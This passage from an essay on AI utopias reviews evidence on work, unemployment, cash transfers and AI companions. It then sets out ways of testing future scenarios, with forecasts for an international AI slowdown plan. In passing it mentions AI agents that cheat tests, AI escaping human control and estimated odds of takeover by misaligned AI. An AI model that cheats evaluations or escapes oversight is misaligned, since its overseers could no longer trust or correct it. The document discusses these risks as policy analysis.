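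Amodei is the least worried of these writers. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he writes that meaning comes "mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". He thinks it is probably a mistake to regard a task as meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. Manton (2024) quotes this passage in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* but gives a different reason not to worry, which is that some tasks will always suit only humans. Amodei's definition of powerful AI leaves few such tasks, at least among those people can do on a computer.

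Amodei's argument deals better with the fear of being outperformed than with the fear of being unnecessary. An average nurse knows that better nurses exist, but they are busy elsewhere and her patients need her. If every patient had an excellent AI nurse, she would lose that reason to go to work, even if she didn't mind being outperformed. Amodei acknowledges that people today can still contribute even if others are better, and that they may find meaning in the economic value they produce. His claim that meaning comes mostly from relationships is also doubtful as a description of people's lives. In the late 1930s, the US government paid writers to record the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans. According to Collier, a 2025 analysis of these stories found that work featured as prominently as family and community, for women as well as men.

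### What people lose with a job

Losing a job makes most people unhappy, and the lost income explains only part of this. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann's *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) followed working-age men in Germany over several years and compared each man's life satisfaction in and out of work. Unemployment reduced satisfaction sharply, and lost income accounted for much less of the fall than the other effects of unemployment. In a later study, Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs recovered somewhat over time, but on average did not return to their earlier level of satisfaction even after they found work again.

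People who lose their jobs also lose their routine. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had nobody in work. The men had more time to read, yet loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a social position and regular activity. She thought people need these things and rarely notice that work supplies them.

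Status matters too. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, comes close to isolating its effect by using German data on people who move from unemployment into retirement. Their life satisfaction rises substantially, even though their days change very little and they are no more useful to an employer than before. People who retire from a job report little change on average. The most natural explanation is that society expects a 60-year-old without a job to look for one but does not expect this of a pensioner. Andrew Clark's work on British households is consistent with this explanation, since unemployment hurt people less where more of those around them were also out of work.

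These results favor *Plan A*. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect, it should ease when hardly anyone has a job. Marienthal is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because nearly everyone there was in the same position and the village still sank into apathy. But the villagers were also very poor, so their case doesn't show how they would have lived on a generous dividend.

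The choice of theory affects how one reads these surveys. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans what they had done the day before and how they had felt. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and sadder when doing the same things. But over the whole day both groups felt about equally good, because the unemployed spent the hours they weren't working on more pleasant things. A hedonist could conclude that unemployment did these people little harm, while anyone who gives weight to people's own judgement of their lives would conclude that it harmed them a good deal.

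### Money without the need to work

Lottery winners receive money without the stigma of unemployment. A famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade with time. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were clearly smaller.

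Lottery winners provide little evidence about life without work, because most keep working. A Swedish study by Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so a winner of $1 million would earn about $11,000 a year less. Those who keep working also remain useful to others, with colleagues who rely on them.

The best evidence on regular payments comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. The programme gave 1,000 people in two US states $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40. They had low incomes, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

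Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the share of them in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower (2.0 in the first version of the paper). Their other income fell by about 16 cents for each dollar transferred. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

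The last result seems discouraging for a society that relies on dividends, but the trial's payments were about a quarter of *Plan A*'s first dividend of $45,000 a year in Webull's account, and everyone knew they would stop. Recipients searched harder for jobs in the final year, and knowing that the money would soon end may also have affected how they felt. Most of them also kept their jobs, and an extra hour or two a week is too little time to show whether a leisure culture would develop. The trial therefore gives some evidence that people get used to extra money, but almost none about whether they could do without work.

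Other trials give no sign that people stop working as soon as they can. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, identifies 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, payments increased the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, though only four of the pilots paid 500 people or more. Miller's *New Research*, a page summarising papers from the OpenResearch trial, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. But they lived among people with jobs and needed jobs themselves once the payments stopped.

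### Friends who need nothing from you

Amodei's hope that relationships will supply meaning depends on people continuing to spend time with each other. Mia's AI is a good companion, and current AI already competes with people for that role. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

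Such a survey cannot show whether AI companions make people lonely or whether lonely people seek them out, but it shows that few users have replaced their human friends entirely. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others used an AI companion, nearly four fifths of companion users would have had such a friendship. Many adults also seem to prefer people. In a US survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 59% of adults who use AI socially said they would rather talk with friends or family.

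AI may affect friendship mainly through uses other than companionship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. The two-week group became somewhat less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after going back to AI, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

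The participants' comments suggest a reason. Without AI, they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from a machine. Someone who asks a neighbour how to fix a tap also gets a conversation, and the neighbour gets to be useful. The effect was modest, the experiment was short, and participants knew whether they had stopped using AI, which could have influenced their answers. Even so, the result is awkward for Amodei because it suggests that some human connection depends on people needing each other's practical help. AI that meets all those needs would remove some of the occasions for friendship.

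This problem should not be overstated. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes international research that links young people's well-being more strongly to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits. A dividend would directly improve household finances and might well help with safety at home.

### When nobody has a job

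None of these groups lives in a society like *Plan A*'s. The table compares what each of them gains or loses.

| Group | Money | Status | Routine | Usefulness to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | Falls | Falls | Mostly lost | Falls, but they can still help family and neighbours |
| Unemployed people who retire | Changes little | Recovers | Changes little | Changes little |
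| Large lottery winners | Rises permanently | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Recipients in the OpenResearch trial | Rises by about 40% for three years | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Most Americans in *Plan A*'s 2037 | Rises enormously | Depends on what replaces jobs | Lost, unless something replaces it | Falls, because AI can do most of what they could offer |

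Evidence on today's unemployed probably overstates some of the harm of a world without jobs. An unemployed man may spend a weekday morning alone because his friends are at work. If nobody had a job, his friends would be free too, and clubs, choirs and colleges would have good reason to open on weekday mornings. He would also have no reason to be ashamed of being out of work, and no job applications to write.

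The same evidence may understate the loss of usefulness. The unemployed people who felt better after retiring could still be useful to their families. Someone who loses a job today can look after a grandchild, drive a neighbour to hospital or retrain for work that somebody needs. In Bostrom's deep redundancy, an AI could do all of these better, and no existing group of people has lived like that.

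Some past societies offer a closer comparison, because they included groups whose place in society did not depend on jobs. Collier discusses courtiers at Versailles, upper-class women in a Midwestern American city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in Boston in the 1950s, who had jobs but cared little about them. The courtiers spent their days on gossip and disputes over rank. The women raised money for hospitals and orchestras, and one told an ethnographer that she got satisfaction from "that illusion of being useful". The Bostonians had warm, close friendships but bullied boys who did too well at school.

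Collier concludes that people can live meaningful lives without work if their peers respect them. She fears that if respect no longer comes from what people do, it will come from their connections and family. She chose three examples out of many, and each has other explanations. Versailles had a king who handed out favours, and the Bostonians had good reason to distrust outsiders. The courtiers and the wealthy women also lived on the labour of people below them and defended their higher position, which people with equal dividends would have less reason to do.

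Her worry is still a reason to see Danaher's games as more than a pastime. A newcomer to a chess club can earn a rating within a few months, whoever their parents are, and the club's strongest players will respect that rating even though a chess program on a phone could beat them all.

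## How can a scenario be tested on paper?

Studies of lottery winners, drug trials and AI agents that cheat each test one claim in a scenario. A reader also has to judge whether the claims are consistent with each other and whether today's world could become the one described. Much of this can be done with careful reading and some arithmetic, without new data.

### Possible, plausible, probable, desirable

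A future is *possible* if it breaks no law of nature or logic. It is *plausible* if a coherent story leads from the present to that future and everyone in the story behaves believably. It is *probable* if it has a high chance of happening, and *desirable* if it would be good.

Readers easily confuse plausibility with probability. In a race between twenty evenly matched horses, any horse could plausibly win, but each has only a 5% chance. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) therefore describes five plausible futures without giving their likelihoods.

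Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on how AI might escape human control. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, so readers can judge only how plausible they are. But people can check some of the claims in a scenario, such as how long a drug trial takes. The argument is therefore too pessimistic about the parts of a scenario, though it is closer to the truth about a whole society in 2040.

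The sociologist Erik Olin Wright proposed a different set of tests in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010). He asked whether an alternative to existing institutions is desirable, viable and achievable. It is viable if, once set up, it would keep producing the intended benefits without side effects that cancel those benefits. It is achievable if people could get there from the present, given who holds power and who would resist.

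A vision can pass some of these tests and fail others. A society in which everyone lives like Mia, alone with perfect entertainment, might run smoothly for centuries, but many people would not want it. Krier's bargaining club for homeowners is attractive and a city could try it next year, but it may not be viable, because an owner can profit by bluffing. *Plan A*'s most obvious difficulty is achievability, since an American president has to propose the deal and China has to accept it.

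A thought experiment such as *Deep Utopia* does not need to be achievable, but a recommendation has to pass all three tests. Wright thought achievability was the hardest to judge in advance, partly because it depends on what people believe. If voters think that no alternative could work, they won't fight for one, so a good argument that a society is viable can also make it more achievable.

### Why detail misleads

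A detailed scenario is easier to check than a vague one, but it tends to seem more likely than it is. Each added detail can only lower a story's probability. For example, the United States and China cannot be more likely to sign a treaty *and* build inspection devices than just to sign the treaty. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

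The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this pattern among professional forecasters. In July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

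The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating the average. The forecasters gave the more detailed scenario over three times the probability, even though every future with both events includes the suspension.

No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. A reader of a scenario usually sees only one version too. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break in relations, while the first group had to think of one themselves. Similarly, a treaty between rivals to slow AI may sound far-fetched until a reader reads a chapter in which Chinese leaders worry about job losses, rogue AI and American dominance. If those are good reasons, the reader is right to find the treaty somewhat more believable, but the chapter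 has also added conditions that must hold for the scenario to come true.

Kahneman and Tversky described a related habit, the *simulation heuristic*, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Someone who has spent a year writing a scenario has imagined it far more thoroughly than Carroll's participants did, and may overestimate its likelihood for the same reason.

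Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply such findings to scenarios about military AI. They warn that planners who start from one scenario tend to stay anchored to it. They also cite a count in which 90% of the nuclear war scenarios written in 1960 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely.

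Their remedy is to change as little as possible about the world and to avoid assuming abilities that people and organisations don't have. This rule works better for institutions than for technology. A reader who applied it in 2020 would have wrongly rejected a story in which AI settled famous open problems in mathematics by 2026, but would have been right to doubt that armies and hospitals could fully adopt a new technology as soon as it appeared.

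Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps helps to correct for a persuasive story. Suppose a good outcome requires eight things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader could therefore find every step convincing even though the scenario as a whole would probably fail.

A hostile reader can use the same arithmetic to make any scenario look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Only key assumptions belong in the multiplication, not details such as a minor character's name, which don't affect whether the society is good. The reader also has to allow for other routes to the same outcome. If a treaty could come about in three independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance of getting one is 49%.

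In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, recalls that he was hostile to *Plan A* at first because he thought too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that this showed how hard the problem is, not that the plan is bad. His change of mind doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed, but a plan with poor odds can still be the best available.

### Five steps

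A reader can test any of the six scenarios as follows:

1. List the key assumptions. To find them, suppose that each claim is false and see whether the society still turns out well.
2. Check whether all the assumptions can be true at once.
3. Ask whether each person, company and government in the story is doing what it would actually want to do.
4. Change one assumption at a time and follow the consequences.
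5. Look for the missing path between the present and the good society.

Altman's two-step proposal, alignment first and then cheap superintelligence for everyone, is short enough to test in full.

**Key assumptions.** The proposal assumes that developers can recognise when they have solved alignment, that the solution will keep working for later models, and that companies will wait for it. It also assumes that something keeps superintelligence cheap and that people who have it won't use it to do enormous harm. Altman's humanoid robots matter less, because a ten-year delay would postpone much of the abundance without ruining the society. Some of the most important assumptions may be ones the author barely discusses. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on AI risk rarely consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, and a reader could look for the same gaps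 in hopeful scenarios.

One test is whether the parts of a scenario are consistent with each other. Altman proposes that superintelligence should serve what people "collectively" want and that a few providers should not control it. An AI that serves collective wishes must sometimes refuse its user, and if everybody could own and modify a copy, some owners would remove the refusals. Altman could avoid this by offering superintelligence only as a service, but then a few providers might control it. Both parts of his proposal can hold only if there are many providers and all of them keep the safeguards in place.

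**Incentives.** A company that delays selling until it has solved alignment will lose customers to rivals that don't wait, so competition makes Altman's first step, solving alignment, harder. But his second step, making superintelligence cheap and widely available, needs competition, because a company with the only aligned superintelligence could charge high prices or keep the system for its own use.

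One way to test a scenario is to change one assumption and see which outcomes are still possible. If alignment takes until 2045, abundance in the 2030s is impossible unless someone releases superintelligence before solving alignment. If robots arrive late but alignment goes well, people still get cheap software, advice and science. The scenario therefore depends much more on how alignment research progresses than on how fast robots are built.

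Altman doesn't explain who would decide that alignment is solved or what would happen if a company disagreed. A regulator that could delay every company's releases would fill this gap and remove the penalty for waiting, but it would also make the proposal much more like *Plan A*.

### Writing the story to see where it breaks

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, turns such questions into a writing exercise. It recommends that anyone with a policy proposal try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. If the story keeps breaking down, the proposal probably has a problem. Scenario scrutiny is meant to test and improve one plan, unlike ordinary scenario planning, which prepares an organisation for several possible futures. The essay names six failures the method can expose.

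| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applause light | The proposal appeals to a value without saying what anyone should do | "Democratic" development of AGI, with no account of how it would work |
| Bad analogy | The new case differs from the old one in an important way | Retraining workers for jobs that AI can also do |
| Uninterrogated consequence | Nobody has asked what happens after the goal is reached | Beating China to AGI with no plan for the year before China catches up |
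| Optimistic assumption | An actor ignores its own incentives for no stated reason | A treaty whose members never look for a way out |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the plan conflict | A verified pause before the technology to verify it exists |
| Missing what's important | The policy does not touch the main problem | Legal liability, when a company must choose between losing control of its AI and losing the race |

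The team found the inconsistency in the table in its own draft. The United States and China paused development before AI became a superhuman programmer, but much of the technology for checking such a pause did not yet exist. The team added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story and changed its present policy priorities to match. This is good evidence that the exercise can improve a plan, although it comes from the people who promote the method.

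To check incentives, the AI Futures Project asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given what everyone else is doing. A commenter objects that the test fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, who may act out of ego or on a whim. The essay allows for actors who pursue their interests badly, as long as the author explains why. A writer can also ask what the leader personally wants, because a president who cares most about looking strong still has incentives, though they may differ from the country's.

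Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies an incentive test to the plan itself. Under the deal, companies publish new algorithms and regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. Over time, the world accumulates computing power and a public list of banned techniques. The reward for cheating grows for as long as everyone else keeps the deal, because a cheater could start using all of these techniques almost immediately. Forethought thinks a single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week.

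The plan's main deterrent is the threat to destroy data centres. In the scenario, China builds new ones in Canada and the United States builds new ones in Mongolia, where the other could easily attack them. This gives both powers a reason to keep the deal, but it also makes the plan depend on Canadian voters. One reader, whom Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine them letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz doesn't consider this problem especially hard to solve if the economics work out. A recommendation should still explain why Canada would agree, and the incentive test has to cover minor actors as well as the first two signatories.

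The AI Futures Project admits that scenario scrutiny has four drawbacks. Readers may argue about minor details, because a story doesn't show which parts are important or how confident the author is in each. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy minister. Its author may become more confident while remaining confused about whatever the story skipped. Both author and reader may also fixate on one path when many others are possible.

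The team therefore treats a convincing story as a minimum requirement. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint and cost estimate. A client should demand both before awarding a contract, but they don't guarantee that the builder deserves it.

Krier rejects even this modest role. He objects that scenarios fix their assumptions, mix prediction with advice and "can create a false sense of coherence". He also thinks it is not very hard to design one that favours a particular outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the team replies that designing a coherent scenario is very difficult. While writing the plan, it often found that ideas it liked conflicted with other parts of the vision. It concedes that it could have separated prediction from advice more clearly.

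The team is right that coherence rules out some stories, but it is a limited test. The team's own *AI 2027* has two endings that follow from the same beginning. The race continues in one and slows down in the other. Both endings are meant to be coherent, so a reader can't use coherence to decide which to expect.

### Laying out the stories nobody wrote

Listing the alternatives systematically can help researchers avoid becoming attached to a single story. In *morphological analysis*, they choose the most important questions about the future, list the possible answers to each and consider every combination. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used this method to develop five futures, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Advanced AI*).

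The team began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI. It kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of each other. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

It then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. Nine such questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers.

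To avoid reading all 512 combinations, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were implausible together. For example, it ruled out an escalating arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot speed up AI research, because it thought neither government would then treat AI as urgent enough. That rule alone removes 128 combinations. The team then grouped the remaining combinations by similar stories and chose its scenarios from these groups.

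The results depend on how carefully the researchers write their rules. One rule, which applies when there is no international agreement, discards any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions seem to contradict each other, but both are true if the developer in front is Chinese, so the rule removes a future that many American policymakers fear.

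The team also excluded futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. It did not think the excluded futures unlikely. A utopian writer might be interested in those futures, so a hopeful future's absence from such a set is weak evidence against it.

The grid can also help to test a finished scenario. *Plan A* corresponds to one combination of answers, and nine other combinations differ from it by a single answer. In one of these, nobody finds an alignment method that works for superintelligence. The plan allows for this, since Rodriguez and Cox say the pause can continue indefinitely. In another, countries make no binding agreement, and no part of the plan can go ahead. A reader with limited time should therefore examine the case for the agreement first.

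Yes-or-no questions are crude, because an agreement can be weak and a technology can partly work. The UK government's 2026 scenarios allow for degrees by scoring each future from 1 to 5 on six axes. GO-Science developed the first version in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They considered five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

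| Axis | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best AI |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
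| Adoption | People use AI regularly but give it little autonomy | AI is everywhere and has considerable autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI replaces large numbers of workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries still compete but share standards for AI |

The scores describe a future but don't rate how good it is. A 5 for labour displacement means that many people lose their jobs, and a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of 2026, so adding up the scores would be meaningless.

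Comparing scenarios axis by axis is more useful. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability but are otherwise very different societies. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution and 4 for security. In Open Frontier, the best freely available models nearly match the companies' own, so it scores 5 for distribution. It scores only 2 for security because criminals and hostile states get capable AI too. Altman and the AI Futures Project both want AI to be widely available, so they need to explain how they would avoid this trade-off.

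*Plan A*'s mid-2030s would score near the top on all six axes. Take-Off is the GO-Science scenario most like it in capability and job losses, but in Take-Off a race between the United States and China leaves security, cooperation and distribution weak. The plan therefore has to reverse the outcome on those three axes while AI becomes just as capable. None of GO-Science's five futures combines AI that capable with strong security. This is only weak evidence against the plan, because GO-Science deliberately left out any action by the British government and writes that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention.

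GO-Science also acknowledges that it generally assumes people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, although law, culture or distrust could prevent this. It has no axis for loneliness, job satisfaction or other effects on society, and suggests that policymakers develop such axes themselves. This omission is serious when judging a utopia, because a society could have safe, affordable AI and excellent international relations while most of its people lived like Mia. Judging a utopia with the six axes therefore requires a seventh for how well people live.

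### What are the odds of *Plan A*?

The AI Futures Project has published numerical estimates for its own recommended plan. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compares it with several alternatives in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports Lifland's estimates. The first two columns of figures give his medians, assuming that the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the plan is to happen.

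| Plan | No takeover by misaligned AI | Great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

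The 42% is conditional on somebody trying the plan. The first version of Hamamoto's article presented it as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, and he later corrected the article. Even if the plan is tried, Lifland thinks there is about a 30% chance that AI does not take over but the future still isn't great.

To estimate the chance that *Plan A* is tried *and* leads to a great future, a reader can multiply the two figures:

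0.42 × 0.03 ≈ 1%, and 0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 6%

With the 5–20% range in the 80,000 Hours summary, which also counts similar plans, the result is 2–8%.

This is a bleak forecast, but it doesn't refute the recommendation. The same calculation for Plan D, 10% times 25–50%, gives 2.5–5%, about the same as for *Plan A*. Yet Lifland thinks a president who tried *Plan A* would be four times as likely to reach a great future as one who raced. The products are similar only because the authors think a race is much more likely to happen.

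A doctor faces the same situation with a patient who dislikes surgery. If surgery cures 42% of patients and tablets cure 10%, the doctor should recommend surgery, even if this patient will probably refuse. The chance of refusal affects the forecast for the patient but not which treatment is better. Likewise, someone who can choose between the plans should compare 42% with 10%.

People who can only campaign for a plan have to consider whether anyone will adopt it. If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to *Plan A*, the chance of a great future would rise by 0.32 points. If the same effort could move three points from Plan D to the less ambitious Plan C+, the chance would rise by 0.45 points. A campaigner could agree that *Plan A* is best and still have good reason to work on domestic regulation.

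The conditional figures may also make *Plan A* look better than it is, because the governments that try it may be unusually capable. Suppose a capable government has a 44% chance of reaching a great future with *Plan A* and a 28% chance by racing, while a less capable one has a 20% chance with *Plan A* and an 8% chance by racing. If nine in ten of the governments that try *Plan A* are capable, but only one in ten of those that race, the overall rates are 42% and 10%, the same as Lifland's. The gap between the plans is then 32 points, but no government would gain more than 16 points by switching from racing to *Plan A*.

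The multiplication is only an illustration, because it combines one author's medians with the range of five authors' estimates. An author who thinks *Plan A* is relatively likely to happen might also think it less likely to work. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but is confident that *Plan A* is substantially better than Plans B to D.

His co-authors' estimates give the same ranking, but they differ on the size of the gap. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover range from 70% to 81% under *Plan A*, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. *Plan A* would improve that chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. A reader who shares Greenblatt's view has less reason to accept the costs and dangers of the deal. All these figures come from the team that wrote the plan,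 so they reflect the team's beliefs more than how the world would respond.

The table leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI. *Plan A* says that a halt might be better than its own proposal, partly because a halt is simpler and so harder for regulators to get wrong. It argues for its own proposal on the grounds that a halt would probably collapse eventually, and researchers would have made less progress on safety by then. The choice between the two depends heavily on how long such agreements last, and the record of arms control is mixed. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

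## How can a scenario be tested against other people and against events?

A writer who checks a scenario alone tends to overlook the same things again. Someone who forgot about Canadian voters when writing a treaty into a story will probably forget them when revising it. Other people may notice such omissions, and events eventually reveal some of the ones that everyone missed.

### Giving the other side a player

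In a role-play exercise, each player takes the part of a government, company or other actor and pursues that actor's goals. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compares ways of thinking about the future of AI, from novels to opinion polls, and concludes that realistic role-play gets too little attention. Novelists get feedback from buyers and critics, who seldom ask whether a book is a good guide to the future, whereas an opponent in a game can challenge a scenario immediately by making a move its designer never expected.

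Avin's conclusion led to a game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play governments and AI companies and choose policies and research projects each turn, and a facilitator tells them the consequences. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Races between teams made the simulated world less stable, protecting AI systems from theft was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

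The AI Futures Project runs a similar tabletop exercise, in which one participant plays the AIs. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had run about 25 of these games before publishing *AI 2027* (2025), and they list them among the things that informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolation and expert feedback. The games helped them develop a plot but did not produce a separate finding.

A single game can show that a plan has a gap. Suppose a group played *Plan A* with a Chinese team whose private goal was to stay in office, and that team used the published list of banned algorithms to prepare a secret project. *Plan A* would need to address this even if it happened in only one game out of twenty. But if it happened in five of the twenty, that wouldn't show that the real China would do it a quarter of the time, because the game's designer decides how fast AI improves and how easily inspectors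 catch a cheat, and the players lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe.

Avin adds that the results depend heavily on the facilitator's skill and on which experts take part, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail the discussion. Games are also better suited to testing some parts of a utopia than others. A day of play can test whether a treaty would survive its first crisis, but not whether people would enjoy their tenth year of living on a dividend.

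### Starting from a good 2045

Backcasting begins with a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day trial of the method that RAND hosted in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

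The organisers gave each of two groups a description of 2045. In *Rising Choir*, there are two humanoid robots for every person, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can decide directly on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. In *The Singularis*, people with and without AI enhancements live together in harmony, and everyone works ten hours a week.

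The day had four stages:

1. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI, to most people's surprise, had made the world flourish. It had to explain what people did between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way.
2. A professional journalist interviewed a spokesperson for each group as if for a story about the book.
3. Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute, which co-organised the event, presented three episodes from history: machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that came with technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries.
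4. The groups revised their accounts, then discussed what governments should do now.

The *Singularis* group found a believable path to enhancement, in which patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI implants, regulators would approve them as treatments, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements. This led the group to ask who would get the enhancements, who would decide, and what to do about those that made people better criminals.

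The other group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. The scenario involved twentyfold growth in 20 years, or about 16% a year, and participants pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity. By the afternoon they had decided that AI would be less transformative than some people expect, so they had mostly stopped looking for a route to the future they had been given.

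The discussions produced three main recommendations. Governments should rethink competition law because AI monopolies can form quickly, acquire enough technical expertise to regulate flexibly, and cooperate internationally so that rules and markets do not fragment. All three are sensible, but they are not specific enough for a minister to act on.

Lempert and colleagues argue that people who disagree about the ideal society can still use backcasting to find near-term policies that suit many versions of it. These three policies suit both versions of 2045, but they would suit a 2045 without robots or implants equally well, so it is hard to tell what the utopias contributed. The organisers did not formally evaluate the method, and they suggest that future participants write their own scenarios.

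### What a panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth survey, from June and July 2026. Respondents predicted what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030, and several of the questions directly concerned utopian claims.

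| Question | Recent figure | Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | Comparable utopian claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 500,000 in 2050 | Amodei: reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, 5–10 years after powerful AI |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 95 years in 2100 | Amodei: human lifespan doubled to 150 |
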